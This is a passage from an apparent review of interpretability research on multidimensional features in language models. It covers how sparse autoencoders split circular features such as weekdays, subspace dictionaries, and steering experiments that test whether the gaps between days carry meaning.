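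Bhalla and colleagues then grouped the latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B by their Ising couplings, without labels. They recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one they had not known about, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. But they describe searching after training as "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the couplings.

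### What two-dimensional plots leave out

The GPT-2 search scores at most four planes per cluster, each spanned by two consecutive principal components. A circle in components 1 and 3 would appear in the plots only edge-on, as a line. The search also averages the scores across planes, so planes without a circle lower the score of a cluster that has one. This affects the weekday cluster, whose circle lies in components 2 and 3 because the first component mostly measures intensity.

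Most clusters probably need more than two dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeats the clustering for the GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs and counts the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance among the directions in each cluster. In clusters of more than three latents, the median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. At those ratios, a cluster of ten latents has about five dimensions in GPT-2 and six in Mistral. The ratios suggest some shared structure, although directions that all differed equally from one another would still give a ratio of about 1.25.

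Two-dimensional scores can also miss dependence among three dimensions. Suppose four equally common categories lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If the principal components line up with these coordinates, every plot of two components shows the corners of a square, so its separability index is zero, as if the components were independent. But any two of the coordinates determine the third. Testing all three dimensions together would reveal this dependence, though it would require searching over many more rotations.

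### Familiar shapes

Circles are easy to recognise in a plot, and interpretability researchers had already seen them in small networks trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks and calendars). Jake Mendel, who wrote the 2024 Apollo Research essay on feature geometry, therefore suspected a streetlight effect, in which researchers had found the weekday and month circles because they were easy to see, while the kind of structure they belong to is much more common. Mendel found it more natural to assume that such structure is everywhere than that activation spaces consist of unrelated directions "plus an occasional circle".

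One of the researchers behind the search replied under the essay that they had looked through thousands of panels of interactive plots, and most clusters did not seem obviously interesting. They listed twelve of the roughly 500 GPT-2 clusters as possibly interesting. These included the days, months and years, as well as numbers, amounts of money, and contrasts such as "up" against "down" and Republican against Democrat, several of which look like one-dimensional scales. In Mistral, only the days and months seemed clearly interesting. The researcher concluded that interesting geometry did not seem ubiquitous, but said the method, the SAEs or the models might be too limited to reveal it.

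Another reader asked whether looking at flat slices had biased the search towards shapes that people can recognise in them. Looking at thousands of plots doesn't rule this out, because someone who can't recognise a shape will miss it every time. Eight GPT-2 clusters scored higher than the weekdays, but none became a standard example. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether they failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, whether most multidimensional features have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering was too weak, or whether few such features exist. The search therefore found candidate multidimensional features in these models, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

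One way to rely less on the eye is to measure how well each of several shapes fits. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from labelled activation vectors, such as vectors for dates labelled with the fraction of the year that has passed. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart any two labels should be. On a line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible, whereas on a circle they nearly coincide. The method then looks for a matrix W that projects the activation vectors x into three dimensions with distances as close as possible to the specified distances d. On activation vectors that it did not use to fit W, it computes a measure of error called stress:

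stress = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, on questions about time. They fitted more than 60,000 projections across models from three families, with between 2 and 70 billion weights. Dates fitted a circle best. When the same sentences led up to a question about the season, the activation vectors at the end of the prompt formed separate clusters instead. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, but this may be because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically.

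The method's flexibility alone does not explain the fits. For durations in Llama 3.2 3B, the negative logarithm of the stress (higher is better) was 2.17 with the true labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones. But different shapes often scored almost equally well. Some ties remained after repeated cross-validation, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the best shape from the rest. They suggest that a model may represent the same values in several valid arrangements at once.

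They also applied the method to cities around the world, and a sphere fitted best in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29, against 2.12 for the next-best shape. If models place cities on a sphere, latitude and longitude would form one irreducible feature. The result is only suggestive, because W may stretch some directions and ignore others.

Supervised scaling uses a numerical score instead of visual judgement, but it needs labels and can only compare shapes that someone has thought of. Tiblias and colleagues took their candidate shapes largely from earlier findings, including the weekday circle, so the bias towards familiar shapes remains.

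### Dividing the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) rotates the whole activation space and splits its coordinates into non-overlapping groups, each defining a subspace, without using labels or an SAE. Training adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation vector and its nearest neighbour within each subspace. These distances are small when a subspace contains a single variable with a limited range of values, because many inputs share nearly the same value. Mixing parts of two variables in one subspace spreads the points over all their combinations and increases the distances.

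Mutual information provides a rough justification for this. Distances to nearest neighbours reflect entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so reducing the entropies of the separate subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. To choose the sizes, Huang and Hahn start with small, equal subspaces and merge two whenever the mutual information between them, divided by their total number of dimensions, stays above a threshold. The size of each subspace therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the threshold, which a researcher sets.

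The method recovered the two correct six-dimensional subspaces in a toy network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features, where at most one feature per group was active at a time. Huang and Hahn compare such a group to an irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues, however, would call it a reducible mixture, like the breeds of dog, so the two searches have partly different targets.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 small using five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, whose roles in the model earlier work had traced. They replaced the component in one subspace at a time with its value from a different input and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The score is 0 when the effect is spread evenly across subspaces and close to 1 when nearly all of it comes from one. Their partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces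 built from clusters of SAE latents, following Engels and colleagues, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

The advantage over SAE clusters comes almost entirely from adjusting for the size and variance of the subspaces. Without those adjustments, the averages are 0.69 and 0.68, and the SAE clusters do better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also report results for the settings that did best on these same tests. The adjustments are reasonable, since replacing a larger part of the activation vector usually has a larger effect, but the evidence against SAE clusters is weaker than the adjusted averages suggest.

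The partition is also too coarse to isolate a weekday plane. Huang and Hahn start from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so the 768-dimensional activation space of GPT-2 small can hold at most 24 of them. Smaller starting subspaces would help, but if GPT-2 stores many more than 768 features in superposition, no partition into perpendicular subspaces can give each feature its own subspace.

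## How sparse autoencoders divide a multidimensional feature

Engels and colleagues could recover the weekday circle from a group of latents only because the SAE had spread the circle over several of them. The number of latents an SAE uses for a feature depends on the SAE's size and training objective as well as on the feature, so the boundaries between neighbouring latents may not correspond to anything in the network.

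### Covering a circle with directions

Suppose a feature's values form a circle, and only one latent may be active on each input. If the SAE has n latents with evenly spaced directions, neighbouring directions are 360/n degrees apart. A point halfway between two of them has the largest angular error, 180/n degrees. With seven latents, the largest error is about 26 degrees, and reducing it to one degree requires 180 latents.

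If two latents may be active at once, four are enough to rebuild every point exactly. As with the pentagon, though, the penalty on strengths is still lower with more latents, because points between two directions need less extra strength when the directions are closer together. The table shows both effects for a circle of radius one, where the total strength is always at least 1.

| Evenly spaced latents | Worst angular error, one latent active | Average total strength, exact reconstruction with two active |
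|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 1.01 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on a circular feature. The loss kept falling slightly as the latents tiled the circle more finely, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. A larger dictionary can therefore split a latent by cutting the same circle into smaller arcs, without discovering any narrower feature.

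*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends both parts of this argument to more dimensions. If a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and the SAE may use only k latents for it, with k smaller than d, the number of latents needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

With one active latent, the exponent is 1 for the circle and 2 for a three-dimensional feature. An exponent of 2 means that reducing the error tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many latents. Once the number of active latents, k, reaches the feature's dimension, d, a fixed set of d axes is enough, though each axis needs a latent for each end if strengths cannot be negative.

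The paper also proves that the penalty on strengths makes a plain set of axes unstable. The penalty shrinks each strength by a fixed amount λ, so two perpendicular axes reconstruct a point up and to the right with an error of (λ, λ). A new latent along the diagonal has a dot product of 1.41λ with that error. This exceeds the penalty of λ per unit of strength, so activating the new latent slightly lowers the total loss. The proof assumes a single feature spread evenly over a sphere and a small enough λ. It does not cover SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths.

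### Shattering, dilution and compact capture

Two perpendicular latents can represent the whole circle if the SAE's constant vector moves the starting point to a corner outside it. Both latents can then be active on every input and serve as horizontal and vertical coordinates. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire explaining the work of Bhalla and colleagues, calls this compact capture, in which a small set of shared latents represents all the points together. In shattering, each point has its own latent. Dilution lies in between, with a moderate number of latents that respond to overlapping regions of different sizes.

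On the circle, compact capture with two latents has an average total strength of at least 2, more than any row of the table, so the usual penalty works against it. The outcome also depends on how many latents the experimenter allows to be active. Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activation vectors by adding points from a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Compact capture was best on this data when the SAE could use about four latents per input. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer, and redundant latents diluted them when it could use more.

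Goodfire then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour, years and days. For each concept, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupies. This is dilution, which Goodfire reports as the outcome in real models. In the temperature example, a latent for cold weather is active at one end of the curve and a latent for extreme heat at the other. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The published reconstruction curve averages over concepts and SAE types, so it could hide an occasional concept that some SAE captured compactly.

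Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly between different SAEs for the same model. But when they compared the SAEs only on inputs from a single manifold, the patterns of activity aligned closely. This is some evidence that the manifold's shape is a property of the model's activations, while how it is divided among latents depends on the SAE.

### How a few features could fill the dictionary

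Tiling uses latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. Suppose feature i is present on a share pᵢ of the inputs and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it receives nᵢ latents. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, the best SAE minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N, the size of the dictionary. An on/off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, the best SAE would represent the N most common ones. On a manifold, however, even the thousandth latent may still help a little.

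If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold represented by n latents falls as 1/n^β, the number of features an SAE represents depends on whether α or β is larger. When α is less than β, that number grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. When β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and most of the latents go to the most common manifolds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would represent only five times as many features, and in a very large dictionary about 70% of the latents would go to the ten most common manifolds. Even a single manifold can limit the number of features represented. In a simulation with one manifold, where all the other features were on/off, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

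Whether real SAEs meet the condition β < α is unresolved. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 by how often they are active. The frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the exponent should be 1 + α, so these slopes seem to imply a negative α, which would put the SAEs outside the harmful regime. Also, if latents tile manifolds, their frequencies are not a reliable estimate of feature frequencies.

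The slow improvement on spheres also disappeared when the points varied in distance from the origin, as those of the weekday cone do. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the pathological regime.

The encoder probably explains the early plateau. A latent becomes active when a dot product exceeds a fixed threshold, which picks out a narrow arc only if all the points have the same radius. A threshold that does this at one radius excludes every point at a smaller radius and admits a much wider arc at a larger one. If the thresholds are zero, each latent responds to half the plane. Exact reconstruction then requires an average total strength of at least 1.27 times the radius, regardless of the number of latents, and four are enough to reach that minimum.

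SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents have a different weakness, which is that they can divide a high-dimensional feature among many more latents when the limit is too low. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* tests them on artificial features of 1 to 16 dimensions, with four features present at a time. When the SAE could use 64 latents per input, a 16-dimensional feature occupied about 32 latents, again two per dimension. When it could use only 32, the same feature occupied about 647 latents and the SAE reconstructed it badly. Four-dimensional features occupied about eight latents in both cases. An activation vector in a language model probably contains many features at once, so even a limit of 64 may leave too few latents for each, which would fit the dilution in Llama.

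In the Gemma SAEs, few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. A circle would need about 26 latents for neighbours to be that close. Michaud and colleagues inspected the closest pairs in only one SAE, and one latent of each pair was never active. The result is evidence against very fine tiling, but the test would not detect a weekday circle cut into seven or twelve pieces. Such coarse tiling would take up little of the dictionary, but no single latent would represent the weekday.

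### When one latent combines two features

The same penalty can also merge features. In the earlier example, four kinds of coloured shape lie at the corners of a square. Latents along the colour and shape axes would represent a blue square with two strengths of 1, for a total of 2, while a single latent pointing at its corner would need a strength of only 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE towards learning composed features such as "blue square" and "red circle" instead of colours and shapes.

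SAEs learn composed features in a toy network that stores two pairs of mutually exclusive properties in two dimensions, even when the strengths of the two properties vary independently between 0 and 1. The points then fill a square, and the latents' average total strength is 0.94 if they lie along the diagonals and 1.00 if they lie along the original axes. If three quarters of the inputs contain only one property, latents along the original axes have the lower average, but the SAEs still do not find them reliably.

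Learning the diagonals may not be a mistake. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the activation vectors contain no record of the pair the experimenter started from. If only the four combinations occur, they describe the data at least as well as the separate properties do. The best reason to prefer colour and shape would be that later layers use them separately, but an ordinary SAE's training doesn't involve the later layers.

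### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Instead of collecting latents into groups after training, one can make each entry of the dictionary a subspace from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with what they call block-sparse featurizers. They divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and limit the number of active blocks. For an activation vector h, the ideal objective is to minimise

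½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of one point from each active block's subspace. Strengths within a block may be negative, and only their combined length, √(z₁² + z₂² + …), determines whether the block is active. That length is 1 everywhere on the unit circle, so dividing the circle among several blocks has no advantage. Rotating the axes inside a block does not change the length, so training no longer favors the diagonals.

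Minimising this objective exactly is generally infeasible, so Fel and colleagues train three approximations. The simplest keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and minimises the reconstruction error. The second does the same but requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions for reading and writing. The third shrinks every block towards zero and penalises the sum of the lengths.

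*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* also keeps the groups of latents with the greatest length, but adds a penalty meant to adapt each group's size. It minimises

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (‖D₁E₁‖* + ‖D₂E₂‖* + …).

Matrix Eₖ computes the strengths of group k, and Dₖ turns them back into an activation vector. The nuclear norm ‖·‖* adds up how strongly the combined matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so the penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions in a group. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the paper proves that the best solution uses one group whose subspace exactly matches the feature's. The proof requires wide enough groups and a small enough penalty, and it does not extend to several features in superposition.

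### Results against ordinary SAEs

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that on artificial mixtures of known shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The blocks still recovered more when the SAE could use as many of its best directions as a block contains. However, the researchers built the data from low-dimensional subspaces, so the test mainly confirms that the method works when its assumption is true.

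InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, is a more informative case. Researchers had already found neurons in it that detect curves. Each curve-detecting neuron or SAE latent responds to a narrow range of orientations, but one 16-dimensional block responded to all of them and arranged them in a closed loop. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, another block tracked the amount of sunlight falling on computer-generated objects, regardless of the object.

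*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 directions. The subspace version arranges its directions in 4,096 groups of six and uses 20 groups per input, while the ordinary SAEs use about 120 latents per input.

| Measure | Subspace dictionary | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying a member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
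| Absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Model's predictions preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption measures how much other latents or groups stand in for the main ones associated with a concept. The third row shows how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activation vector. The last row shows whether a short description of a latent or group predicts when that latent or group is active. The subspace dictionary keeps concepts together better, but its reconstructions are slightly less accurate and its groups are harder to describe.

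The first row probably exaggerates the advantage. The test allowed six directions per family, chosen by how well they detect the family as a whole, and excluded any latent active on fewer than half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday alone would be excluded, although a set of such latents would identify the day very well. With 24 directions, the gap narrowed to 8.1 percentage points (94.8% against 86.7%).

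Subspace dictionaries also reduce splitting but don't eliminate it. In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of an ordinary SAE responded selectively to the names of months, while eight groups did in a subspace dictionary with half as many directions.

### Does block size find a boundary or assume one?

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE is biased towards concepts that fit the assumptions built into its design. In a subspace dictionary, training determines which directions share a block, but the experimenter sets the same maximum number of dimensions for every feature.

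Reconstruction accuracy keeps improving as blocks grow, so it cannot determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead trained dictionaries with different block sizes and counted the bits needed to describe DINOv3's activation vectors to a fixed accuracy. The total was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell somewhat as the number of blocks grew. They also measured each block's stable rank, which is the total squared size of its strengths divided by the part along the strongest direction. It averaged about three even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions. This is better evidence of the right size than a good fit at a preset size, because the blocks could have used more dimensions.

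The stable rank measures how concentrated the variation is, and it can be much lower than the number of dimensions in use. For example, as a curve makes one full turn, the contribution of the curve block in InceptionV1 goes once around a circle in one plane, twice in a second plane and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the variance is evenly spread within each plane, each direction in the first plane holds 29.5%, so the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4, even though the three planes span six dimensions. A dictionary with three-dimensional blocks would have had to split this feature across blocks.

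The penalty in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* only partly adjusts the size of the groups. In a test on artificial features with known dimensions, each group could use up to ten dimensions. For one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced the number of dimensions in substantial use from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still an overestimate. Groups that are too small cause the opposite error. With groups of eight dimensions, the dictionary divided 16-dimensional features between about two groups. For GPT-2, narrowing the groups from six dimensions to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%.

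Even with the right number of dimensions, a block may contain more than one feature, because the objective adds a penalty of λ for each active block. In the example of coloured shapes, colour and shape always occur together, so the penalty is λ if they share a two-dimensional block and 2λ if they have separate blocks. The shared block has the lower penalty even if colour and shape are independent, in which case the test of Engels and colleagues would separate them. Fel and colleagues themselves doubt that blocks are the right assumption for language, where features may be hierarchical or overlap.

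Features that never occur together can also share a block without increasing the training loss, if the block has enough dimensions. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional block responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. The block may represent a broader feature for expressions of time. Alternatively, it may hold several features that fit into six dimensions and that the autoencoder didn't separate because doing so wouldn't reduce the loss.

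## Whether the points between known values mean anything

A dictionary of subspaces could isolate the weekday plane perfectly without showing which points in it represent anything. Ordinary sentences produce seven clusters of activation vectors, one for each day, and researchers draw a curve through them. Points on the curve between Monday and Tuesday could represent late Monday evening, or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. They could also represent nothing, in which case the ring is only a curve drawn on the plot.

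### Representation manifolds and the continuity assumption

A representation manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space on which the values of a feature lie. In Modell and colleagues' notation, each value has its own direction, so a feature with only seven values gives seven points, and any curve through them is added by the analyst.

Distances along the curve of a continuous feature may also be meaningful. Modell and colleagues assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby directions depends only on how far apart their values are, and falls as that distance grows. They prove that the length of any path along the manifold is then proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 at first seemed to break this rule, because recent years lie further apart than early ones. The fit became very good (a correlation of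 0.99) once they measured each year by log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release in 2019. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. The theorem doesn't apply to the seven days of the week, since no continuous path leads from one to another.

Researchers who treat every point on a fitted curve as a meaningful value of the feature are making what Gupta and colleagues call the continuous manifold assumption. Two findings would support it. The first is that some real inputs produce activation vectors between those for the known values, and the second is that these vectors affect the rest of the network as intermediate values would.

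Practical work can make this assumption without any such evidence. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering, samples random points along the whole of a fitted weekday curve, including the gaps between days. It inserts each point into a model and checks whether the resulting text is about days of the week. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday passes if the model writes about either day, so a good score doesn't show that the midpoint has a meaning of its own.

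### The case for a continuous weekday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots formed the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Their definition of a multidimensional feature does not require continuity, but they thought intermediate values would make the circle more convincing as a representation of time. So they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activation vectors onto the weekday plane. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. They showed this in a plot, but did not compare these phrases with ones unrelated to time.

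In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the curve by steering along it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation vector at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer. They averaged the vectors that shared a correct answer and drew a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven days and for everything else. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, while straight-line distances between activation vectors correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.89.

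They then moved the activation vector from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the fitted activation curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but along a straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The straight line's outputs were also further from the output curve, with a total distance of 0.93 against 0.34. Finally, they searched for activation vectors that would produce outputs along the output curve. The path they found followed the fitted activation curve better than a straight line did (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42).

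These results are good evidence that the order of the days matters for steering, but weaker evidence about the gaps between neighbouring days. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from any day. The line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 from the centre, so it almost coincides with the curve. The curve's advantage must therefore come mostly from distant pairs of days. In the gaps, the output curve is itself an interpolation, so staying close to it does not show that the model would produce such outputs without steering. The comparison also favours the curve slightly, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation vector, while steering along the curve replaced only 64 of its dimensions.

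We would also expect a smooth change in probability if the two answers were entirely separate, with no value between them. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose Monday's logit is 4 higher than Tuesday's at Monday's point and 4 lower at Tuesday's point, and the difference changes steadily in between. If these two days are the only possible answers, the probability of Monday is 98% at Monday's point, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 2% at Tuesday's point.

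Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a simulated valley. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video and fitted a curve to its activation vectors. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering in a straight line gave blurred or ambiguous positions. The points on the curve between two positions have a known meaning, because they correspond to places the car passes through in the training data.

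### Steering at layer 2 and at layer 28

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the weekdays but steered much earlier, before most of the network's computation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using 20 sentence templates with each of the seven days. They avoided arithmetic questions in the main experiment because requiring a weekday as the answer might itself make the representation look discrete. In Llama, day names received 74% of the next-token probability after an arithmetic question but only 2% at the end of sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train."

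To move a sentence about Monday to a position u on the curve, they replaced the activation vector h at the weekday token with

x = h + σ(u) − c.

Here σ(u) is the point on the curve at position u, and c is the average activation vector for Monday. When u is another day's position, this adds the difference between the two days' averages. The rest of the sentence's activation vector does not change.

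At layer 2 of Llama, equal steps around the curve had very unequal effects. The output and later activation vectors hardly changed near a day, then changed quickly in the gap before the next one, so a plot of the total change looks like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The difference between days and gaps also grew from layer to layer after the intervention, so it did not arise only in the final conversion to words.

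A staircase could be peculiar to the path they chose. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive the network is to small changes of any kind, using the Jacobian matrix J. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which entry i of the layer-28 activation vector changes when entry j of the layer-2 vector changes. They summarised the matrix with the norm

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²),

where the sum runs over all entries. A small norm means that small changes at layer 2 have little effect later, whatever their direction. They computed it on a grid covering the weekday disc, from the centre to 1.6 times the radius of the ring. The norm had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday, and these regions of low sensitivity continued outwards beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

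The table gives the sensitivity in the gaps divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together (‖J‖) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

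The effect is large along the ring and modest in other directions. In GPT-2 XL it is nearly absent in those other directions, so the evidence for spokes comes mainly from Llama and Mistral.

Earlier experiments had found that activation vectors from real inputs tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. The seven minima therefore suggest that activation vectors from real inputs lie near the seven days and not in the gaps between them. Gupta and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know what causes these plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies where real activation vectors lie.

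The pattern may also arise because the vocabulary contains seven separate words for the days, whose logits change strongly as one steers around the ring. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a leading space) from Llama's output before computing the probabilities. The overall change became smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same sevenfold pattern. The logit for each day's name changed most near its own day, whereas the tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays. Their output directions were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' were. The names of the days therefore strengthen the pattern without fully explaining it.

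Gupta and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. In the same model, steering the day named in the question at layer 2 produced steps, and steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth change. At layer 2, a classifier could identify the answer from the position before it only 12% of the time, slightly below chance, so that position does not yet contain the answer. The two studies therefore agree on the measurements but steered different representations. The smooth result comes from a point where little computation remains between the activation vector and the logits.

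But the steps alone do not prove that the weekday is discrete at layer 2, because later layers could be rounding a continuous quantity to the nearest day. To rule this out, one has to look for inputs that put activation vectors in the gaps between days.

### Looking for something between the days

The points between weekdays on the ring might represent time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this by giving Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours, and reading the activation vector at the weekday token. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. The small part inside the plane followed the pattern that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the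 ring represented time continuously, with each day's point at noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees from that point. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size, so the shifts may not represent time.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether small shifts between weekdays affect the model's predictions. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model has to complete with an hour, and computed the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a time. Steering the weekday token up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size had an equally negligible effect. They also steered by the same amount along the direction in which "late" sentences differ from "early" ones, after removing the part that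 runs along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model thus represents the time of day in a usable form, but not as a position between two weekdays.

The gaps might instead represent doubt about which day is meant, which would fit the smooth transfer of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the two days and how strongly the wording favoured one of them. They read the activation vector at the final full stop. Most vectors stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one of the two named days. As the wording became more balanced, they moved inwards by 21% to 27% of their distance from the centre. As it came to favour the other day, they appeared on that day's line and moved outwards again. If the model had averaged the two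 days' points, an even mixture of Monday and Wednesday would have been in Tuesday's direction, at about 62% of the ring's radius.

Averages would have hidden this, because the average of a cluster near Monday and a cluster near Wednesday lies between them even if no single activation vector does. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same result for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly, which is a weakness because the continuity assumption is most plausible between neighbours.

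Time and doubt are only two guesses, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at natural text. They collected 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and analysed the other 32,799. At first the gaps between days looked full, because the activation vectors for a single day scattered around their average by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

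Most of this scatter was unrelated to the day. For each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final word with each of the other six days, which gave seven activation vectors with the same preceding text. The text shifted all seven together and sometimes changed the size of the ring, but barely rotated it. Subtracting the average of the seven removed the common shift, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters.

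This test covers only text before the day's name. In "Tuesday night", "night" cannot affect the activation vector at "Tuesday", because these models process text from left to right. It could affect later positions, but there the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its radius. Even so, the test is broader than the other two, because it would have detected any common use of the gaps that depends on the preceding words, including uses nobody had thought of.

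The days still lie in a plane in calendar order, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the circle is an illusion. The order may reflect how often words for the days occur together in text. But an ordered arrangement in a plane need not represent a continuous quantity. The spokes fit Olah's account of linear features, in which each value has its own ray. The boundary among dimensions does not change, because the separability and mixture indices depend on the seven clusters and not on the curve between them.

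### Counting the characters in a line

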